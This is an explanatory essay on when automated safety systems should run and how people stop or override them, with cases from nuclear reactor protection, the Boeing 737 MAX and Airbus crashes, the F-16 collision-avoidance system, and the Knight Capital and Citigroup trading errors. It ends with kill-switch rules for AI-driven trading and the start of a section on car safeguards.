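Operators must be able to start a protective action by hand. The controls need to have power, be within reach in the time available, and keep working if the protection system's computer fails. An early guide, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, added that a manual start should depend on as little equipment as possible. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers that should have shut down Unit 1 failed twice in four days to open on an automatic signal, because poor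 maintenance had left their relays badly worn. Operators shut the reactor down manually both times, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*.

Once a protection system begins an action, the action must run to completion. Designers ensure this with a "seal-in", a circuit that maintains the command even if the signal that triggered it disappears. Without one, a pump might stop halfway because a reading had briefly returned to normal. A seal-in does not physically prevent an operator from intervening later, so it would not necessarily have kept the pumps running at Three Mile Island.

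Stopping the protection system from acting is meant to be much harder. As in chemical plants, only qualified staff may bypass a safety system, and the control room must show which systems are out of action. At a reactor, staff also need the control room operator's permission. After Three Mile Island, the NRC included automatic indication of bypassed systems in its action plan. Some bypasses are necessary to start a reactor, because the low pressure during startup would otherwise trigger a shutdown. The protection system must remove these bypasses automatically when conditions change.

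At Chernobyl, operators could disable protections by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. In its guidance, the NRC rejects any test procedure that requires such wires while a reactor is producing power. After the accident, the Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had banned bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power and had introduced a two-key system for the bypass. They also made the control rods move faster and added a numerical display of the rod reserve to the control room.

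The last of these principles is the "30-minute rule", under which designers may not rely on anyone to do the right thing in the first half hour of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the rule to faults that typically develop in less than 30 minutes. Safety systems should start automatically, and "no human intervention should then be necessary" to keep the plant safe. Operators may still act sooner. Under the American guidance, designers should justify, case by case, any protective action that they leave to a person.

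Chernobyl's design failed this test badly because its safety depended on operators reacting to a power surge that could develop faster than they could respond. Three Mile Island would have passed, at least for its emergency pumps, which started automatically. The 30-minute rule protects a plant when operators fail to act, but it doesn't prevent them from intervening when they shouldn't, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

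In the United States, applications filed since 13 May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, while many older plants may follow its predecessor, IEEE 279, or the terms of their original licences. In December 2025 the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which adds a requirement to address common-cause failures, such as one software error that disables every backup at once. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the planned date for the final rule, with a wider rewrite of reactor licensing and safety rules due in February 2027. ONR has also put a 2026 edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* out for consultation.

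### When the automatic action is wrong

Operators sometimes have good reason to stop an automatic action. A faulty sensor may start emergency cooling in a healthy reactor, and the crew at Three Mile Island worried about overfilling, which was a real danger. If the rules make intervention too difficult, operators may be unable to stop the protection system from damaging the plant.

A simple calculation shows why the rules still favor letting protective actions run. Let *p* be the probability that the plant needs the action, *S* the harm from an unnecessary action, and *L* the harm from going without a necessary one. Stopping the action makes sense only if (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be below *S*/(*S* + *L*). If losing the core is 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the operator should intervene only when more than 99.9% sure that the alarm is false.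 By the same calculation, a 0.1% probability that a shutdown is needed is enough to justify starting one. Operators in a control room full of alarms can easily have grounds for that much suspicion, but they can rarely be 99.9% sure that an alarm is false.

The calculation assumes that a needless protective action does little harm, which designers have to ensure. Chernobyl's designers did not, and the shutdown itself was dangerous. The assumption also holds better for some safety functions than for others. Under the NRC's guidance, shutdown systems should fail in the tripped state, so that a fault stops the reactor. For many of the systems that start pumps or move valves, the guidance allows a failure to leave the component as it was, because operating it at the wrong moment may do damage.

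Designers can also reduce false starts by requiring two sensors to agree, as chemical plants do. Many reactor protection systems have four channels and act when any two detect danger. If a sensor fails, the system should normally count its channel as a vote for action. An operator may instead bypass the channel, and then two of the remaining three must agree.

The whole system can still act wrongly. The American guidance allows an operator to prevent the "unnecessary initiation" of a protective action, but the crew at Three Mile Island believed that the extra water was unnecessary. A better safeguard is to set the conditions for stopping in advance and base them on more than one measurement. If the operators had been required to check the pressure and temperature for signs of boiling before adjusting the pumps, they would have had to leave the pumps running.

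Planned bypasses need limits too, even when the reason for them is sound. The Chernobyl test started many hours late, and the reactor ran for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked. This did not affect the accident, but a time limit like those chemical plants set for bypasses would have required someone to restore the cooling, or at least to ask for permission again.

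## Airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX and who has the last word

An airliner in flight has no stop button because it can't stop safely until it lands. When its automation goes wrong, the pilots have to take over and keep flying. In 2018 and 2019, two crews lost control of Boeing 737 MAX airliners after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died. Both crews had switches within reach that could cut the system off, but one crew never used them and the other used them too late to recover.

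### What MCAS did

A pilot raises or lowers an aircraft's nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail called elevators. The horizontal tail surface, the *stabilizer*, also tilts. Pilots "trim" the stabilizer, or adjust its tilt, so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. On the 737 an electric motor moves the stabilizer. Pilots control the motor with switches on the control wheel, or they can move the stabilizer by hand by turning a large wheel beside their seats.

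The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

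A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The aircraft's two flight control computers alternated between flights, each reading the vane on its own side. A single faulty vane could therefore trigger MCAS.

Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, but in 2016 raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again and could move the stabilizer by up to the full limit. Because the limit applied to each activation separately, repeated activations during a lasting false reading could move the stabilizer further than the limit in total.

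Boeing had also removed a simpler override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS was meant to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that override whenever MCAS was active.

Pilots could still stop MCAS with either of two cut-out switches between their seats. Either switch cut power to the stabilizer motor, which also disabled the pilots' own trim switches and left them to trim with the hand wheel. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim.

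### The crew that used the switches

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar in Indonesia for Jakarta. Technicians had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

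The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in the investigations of both crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this crew coped. MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and the pilots trimmed it back up. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cut-out switches to cut the power to the trim motor. He restored the power, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

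The override worked, but the next crew did not learn about it. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and another warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches. The faulty sensor stayed on the aircraft.

### Lion Air Flight 610

A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning with the same false reading. The stick shaker started, and messages warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS, but their manuals and training had not mentioned the system. Less than three minutes later they retracted the flaps, and MCAS resumed.

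MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it with his trim switches each time, while the first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Nobody moved the cut-out switches. Air traffic controllers, who had heard only of a "flight control problem", kept giving the crew new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much trimming it took to hold the nose up. The first officer trimmed in bursts too short to counteract MCAS. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, but the aircraft dived into the Java Sea a minute after he took control. All 189 people on board died.

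An alert telling pilots that the two vanes disagreed could have helped. Boeing had intended it to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software mistake it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, as about a fifth of airlines had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

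Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual. If a false reading caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to move the switches to cut-out and leave them there. The change included a note that pilots could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column.

On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed part of this procedure. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. Each unit of stabilizer position is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

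| Time | Event | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS starts for the first time and runs for nine seconds | From 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS starts again; captain trims against it for nine seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | Crew moves the switches to cut-out | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
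| 5:41:49 | First officer tries the hand wheel and says it is not working | 2.3 |
| 5:43:11 | Crew has restored the power and trims briefly | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS starts for the last time | From 2.3 to 1.0 |

The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer more than two degrees further nose-down than it had been before MCAS first activated. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The US design standard allows 75 pounds in tests of brief two-handed pulls and 10 pounds for longer ones.

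The engines were still close to takeoff thrust, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. As it sped up, the air pressed harder on the tail, making the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. The crew eventually switched the power back on, probably to regain electric trim, but used the trim only in two short bursts. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew pulled back with a force that investigators calculated at up to 180 pounds but could not raise the nose, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

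The order of the steps mattered. If the crew had held the trim switches until the column felt light before cutting the power, the stabilizer would have stayed near its proper position. They would have had to work this out while the column shook, the speed readings disagreed, and a voice warned them not to sink.

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance, and France's air accident investigators, the BEA, made a similar criticism. According to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), the BEA believes the crew used too little electric trim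 and failed to reduce thrust, which together made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable.

The recorder data support the French account of the forces, but they also show that a single bad reading left a crew with about 40 seconds of confusion in which to complete several steps correctly and in order. Both explanations can be true, and the design made the consequences of the errors much worse.

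### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. It depended heavily on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, immediately trim away the force on the column, and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

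Boeing assessed, among other cases, a fault equivalent to three seconds of unwanted trim. In three seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 0.8 degrees, a third of the movement in a full activation. On both flights that crashed, the captain began trimming against MCAS more than ten seconds after the first activation started, when that activation had already finished. Both captains pulled on the column immediately, but on the MAX that no longer stopped the stabilizer.

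Boeing's simulator tests left out most of what made the real flights confusing. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger it, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings about airspeed and altitude. In the real flights, these alarms began before MCAS activated, and they pointed to other procedures. MCAS also stopped and started, whereas the runaway stabilizer procedure described continuous movement. Pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself after takeoff, because another automatic function often moves it then.

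The three crews who faced the fault all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alarm that might accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were for standards, and then a requirement, for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alarms sound together.

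Aircraft designers could hardly adopt the 30-minute rule used for reactors, because the pilots are flying the aircraft the whole time. But designers can make sure that a slow or mistaken response from the pilots doesn't destroy the aircraft.

### A grounding with conditions for restart

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a design change, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA was still relying on the revised procedure when the Ethiopian crash happened three months later.

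China grounded its MAX fleet the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA issued its grounding order on 13 March. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their destinations but could not take off again with passengers. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, though some countries kept it longer.

The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 but set conditions for each aircraft to carry passengers again. Airlines had to install the new flight control software and a working alert for when sensors disagree, separate some of the stabilizer wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors, and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. (The AI model Claude Fable 5 also returned to service only after its developer had fixed a specific weakness, as Perez recounts.) Conditions like these make it harder to end a stop just because it has become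 expensive. They also gave other regulators something to check, and several added their own requirements.

Boeing describes three changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Pilots can always overcome its maximum effect by pulling on the control column.

The first change makes a false activation less likely. When the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it switches MCAS off. Switching it off is acceptable because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres, while a false activation can happen on any flight.

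The limit on MCAS's effect matters more if both sensors are wrong. When the aircraft's nose drops, a pilot will pull back, and this is now enough to keep control even if the pilot has not identified the fault, found a switch or heard of MCAS. Pilots can still use the cut-out switches, and they now have more time to do so.

European regulators also allowed crews to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stick shaker warning. This removes a warning the crew might need later in the flight, but the regulators judged that a column shaking for no reason was the greater danger to a crew already dealing with a failure.

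### Airbus limits that acted on false data

In normal operation, the flight computers on most Airbus airliners prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft, banking too steeply or overstressing the airframe, however hard they move the controls. On 7 October 2008, those protections injured people on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 on board.

The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its computers compared their readings. If one reading suddenly jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that this method failed when a faulty data unit sent out brief false spikes and a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers treated the second spike as a valid reading, which indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, so they pushed the nose down.

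The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The false command lasted less than two seconds but threw unbelted passengers and crew against the ceiling. A second false command followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia, and Airbus later changed the software.

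The aircraft recovered because the false data came in short bursts. In November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao had a more persistent error. Two of its three sensors had frozen at the same angle, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots could level it by holding the sidestick well back. After consulting the airline's technicians, they switched off one of the units that supplied the data. This put the computers into a mode without the fixed limit, and the aircraft flew normally.

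Even a "fixed" limit can therefore have a cut-out, but the pilots have to know that switching off a data unit will remove the limit. The Lufthansa case also shows the weakness of relying on agreement between sensors. A 737 has only two vanes. If the Lufthansa plane had had only the two that froze, its computers would have detected no disagreement.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force took the opposite risk when it gave a computer the power to fly its F-16 fighters away from the ground. Pilots can become disoriented and fly into terrain, or they can lose consciousness in hard turns, which makes a warning of little use.

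The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and acts only when there is just enough time left to recover. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, before returning control to the pilot. In 2016 in Arizona, it pulled a student pilot's aircraft out of a dive after he had blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

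The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot's mission. The order makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them away from their targets. The system avoids most conflicts with the pilot by waiting until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also cancel a recovery by holding down a switch on the stick, which an unconscious pilot is unlikely to do by accident.

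### Who should have the last word

The best argument for limits that pilots can override is that a computer acts only on its sensors and on situations its designers foresaw. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and recovered from a dive by pulling about 5 g, twice what the aircraft was designed to withstand in normal service. The plane was badly damaged but landed safely. A fixed limit of 2.5 g might have kept the crew from pulling out in time. Newer Boeing airliners such as the 777 resist a pilot who approaches a limit, but let the pilot exceed it by applying extra force.

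Fixed limits help most when a pilot has no time to judge how far to go. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull an Airbus sidestick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest safe climb. Without that protection, the pilot has to pull hard enough to miss the mountain but gently enough to avoid a stall. The China Airlines case can also be used to argue for protection. The crew had let the aircraft slow down and roll over after one engine lost power, so better protection earlier might have made the desperate pull unnecessary.

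Air France Flight 447 provides evidence for both sides. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers turned off the stall protection because their data was no longer reliable. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The protection would have prevented the stall, but it shut off during a sensor failure, which is also when pilots are most likely to be confused. The NTSB compares the crew's difficulty understanding successive messages with what happened on the two MAX flights.

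Accident rates don't settle the argument, because Boeing and Airbus aircraft differ in age, routes and training as well as in their limits. Individual cases are more informative. There is a strong case for letting the F-16 system override the pilot, because it intervenes briefly, when the pilot has almost certainly failed, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. MCAS could act for minutes on bad data from one sensor, against pilots who were awake and correctly trying to pull the nose up.

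The stall protection on an Airbus falls between the two. It guards against a common and deadly mistake, and investigators knew of no other case like Qantas 72 in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That record justifies a fixed limit in normal flight, as long as the crew has a quick and well-practised way to remove it when the data are wrong. The Lufthansa pilots had to ask for the procedure over the radio, and a month later European regulators ordered it added to the flight manual.

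## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the mandatory kill switch

A kill switch can stop a trading program at any moment without physical danger, but it can't undo the trades the program has already made. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Its system stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the fault, and the firm lost more than $460 million. EU law now requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders immediately. This would have solved only part of Knight's problem, because cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades.

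### The old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The failure began in SMARS, an order router that split a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 10,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. SMARS was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent.

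An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending orders without limit.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

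From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system at Knight e-mailed a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. The messages were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Forty-five minutes

After the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders and kept sending them after the parent orders were filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 1,500 trades a second, each for around 100 shares, so no single trade looked alarming.

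Senior staff saw a large position building up from the start in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. On average, the firm was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic limit would have stopped it almost at once. The monitoring program did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from because the account mixed trades from several sources.

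The engineers tried to repair the router while it was running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rolling back is often a sensible first step when a system fails after an update, but here the older version was the dangerous one. Incoming orders that carried the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

### What a kill switch would have had to do

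Cancelling Knight's outstanding orders would have achieved little by itself, because the router would have kept sending new ones. A useful kill switch had to stop all eight servers from sending orders, or cut the router's connection to the exchanges, and then cancel any orders that remained. It also had to work before anyone had diagnosed the fault, since switching off the eighth server would have been enough at first, but nobody knew it was the source.

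It is less obvious who should have pressed the kill switch. The senior staff watching the positions could see that something was badly wrong, but not why. The engineers knew the router but were busy trying to fix it. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted a system that handled at least about 1% of US share trading, including customers' legitimate orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm could, for example, instruct whoever is watching the risk monitor to disconnect the router if a position passes its limit and nobody can explain it within a minute.

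The cost to Knight would have been high even if someone had promptly decided to stop trading. If its positions grew at a steady rate, they would already have reached about $740 million after five minutes. The first safeguard therefore had to be automatic. Knight already had an automatic mechanism elsewhere that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

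Knight also had an earlier chance to look for gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

### The rules on stopping

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by the agency's staff, explains that brokers need controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a pre-set credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

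The American rule focuses on keeping bad orders out of the market. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle. The SEC treated the firm's lack of guidance on disconnecting as a breach of a broker's general duty to manage the risks of its market access.

EU law is more explicit about kill switches. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must have direct access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

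The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the function can combine switches and procedures, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) adds a backup outside the firm by requiring trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance when the member is technically unable to do so or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

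A different provision of Regulation 2017/589 might have helped Knight more. It requires firms to limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat automatically. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Firms must also have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and someone independent of the trader must watch them.

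### What remains after the orders are cancelled

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so when Knight's router stopped, the firm still owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (a long position). It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in another 74 stocks (a short position) and would need to buy them back.

The eventual loss was about 7% of the combined value of these positions. Knight probably caused much of it by moving prices against itself, since a firm that drives a price up by buying is likely to get less than it paid when it sells. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

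Cancelling orders can also create risk. Suppose a bank has bought $100 million of shares from a client and a program is gradually selling them to reduce the bank's risk. If somebody triggers the kill switch when half are sold, the bank still has $50 million of shares, and a 4% fall in the market would cost it $2 million. The program's sales were a *hedge*, a trade that offsets the risk of another, and an indiscriminate stop cancels hedges along with faulty orders. If the firm is a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell, its withdrawal also leaves other traders with fewer people to trade with.

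The EU regulation requires firms to have a policy on when to use the kill function and an alternative way to manage their outstanding orders and positions. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. Cancelling every order resembles a category 0 stop on a factory machine, while an orderly withdrawal is closer to a category 1 stop.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

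At Citigroup's London trading firm, by contrast, software partly contained a human error on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a total of about £62 million, and each described the incident in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To hedge part of that risk, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

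One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index price, which would normally have exposed the mistake. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which the trader mistook for the expected $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 am a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Its two options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, gave no figure. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

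| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount still able to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | None | $444 billion |
| Soft warnings, which the trader overrode | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation, which the trader accepted | None | $196 billion |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

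The software was selling in small pieces over the day, so only a fraction of the order reached the market. At 9:07 the trader noticed a rapidly growing short position and went back to find the error. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad European index had fallen by just over 4%, and the firm lost $48 million.

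The firm was already required to have a kill function, but for the first ten minutes nobody there realised that its own orders were connected to the market's fall. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave. The desk covering for it was answering clients' questions about the fall and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

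### A warning or a hard block

A *soft block* is a warning that the trader can dismiss, while a *hard block* stops an order and cannot be overridden by the trader acting alone. At Citigroup, the hard blocks stopped more than half the order by value, and the soft blocks stopped none of it.

The trader was convinced the order was worth $58 million, and a list of hundreds of warnings did little to change that. People who often see harmless warnings learn to click through them, as doctors do with some medication alerts. The design made this easy because the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without reading them.

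A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That was nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, so even a limit that high would have caught the error without blocking ordinary trades. The London desk had hard blocks only on individual orders, set at $2 billion or 200 million shares each. Citigroup added the $4 billion limit there within two weeks and cut the value limit on individual orders to $250 million.

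Limits can also stay loose long after the reason for loosening them has gone. One of the firm's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. Like the forgotten air tube at La Porte, the temporary change had no removal date. On the day of the error, this control suspended only eight orders.

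A hard block that is too strict can prevent a large but legitimate hedge, which leaves the firm exposed. The European Commission's regulation therefore allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it, so the person who may have made the mistake cannot use it alone.

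ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as one. Traders must not split an order to get around a block. The briefing also strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds, and suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss them, such as re-entering the order's details.

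Whether re-entering a figure catches an error depends on which figure the trader has to enter. If the software had required the number of units again, the Citigroup trader would probably have typed 58 million a second time, and the entries would have matched. If it had required the total in dollars, the trader would still have typed 58 million, but the software could have compared that with the $196 billion in the final confirmation box.

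The briefing also addresses the kind of fault Knight had. Limits on individual child orders are not enough, because each order may be small. Under the briefing, firms should also limit the parent order and check that the child orders together do not exceed it. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out how supervisors should interpret binding rules.

### Pauses that need no human

Exchanges have automatic stops of their own. A *circuit breaker* suspends trading in a share or a whole market after a sharp price movement. The American "limit up-limit down" mechanism prevents trades outside a price band that follows recent prices, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Nobody has to recognise an error or decide to act, and the pause gives people time to find out what happened.

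A large enough price move triggers a pause whatever its cause, so a pause can halt trading after genuine bad news or miss a mistake spread thinly across many shares. It also stops everyone from trading the affected shares, including firms that need to hedge, and leaves a firm like Knight with the positions it has already built. The SEC staff therefore treat these mechanisms as a way to limit damage, and consider it critical to stop erroneous orders before they enter the market.

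### When the trader is an AI model

Some firms now use AI models to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human involved. The EU's main rules on algorithmic trading do not mention AI, and the EU AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The limits and kill functions in the trading rules are therefore the main controls on AI-based trading in the EU.

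When firms set those limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals a model might produce. It warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change in a model's output. A change to the kill switch itself should also prompt a firm to consider retesting.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for its trades. ESMA wants contracts to give the firm an unconditional ability to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help.

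## Cars: driver monitoring, disabled safeguards and robotaxis that stop

New cars in the European Union have devices that monitor the driver, and the driver may override or silence most of them. When a car drives itself, the person has to monitor the car instead. If nobody is supervising the car, it must be able to stop by itself. This is easier than landing an aircraft, but the car can still stop in a dangerous place.

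### What EU drivers may switch off

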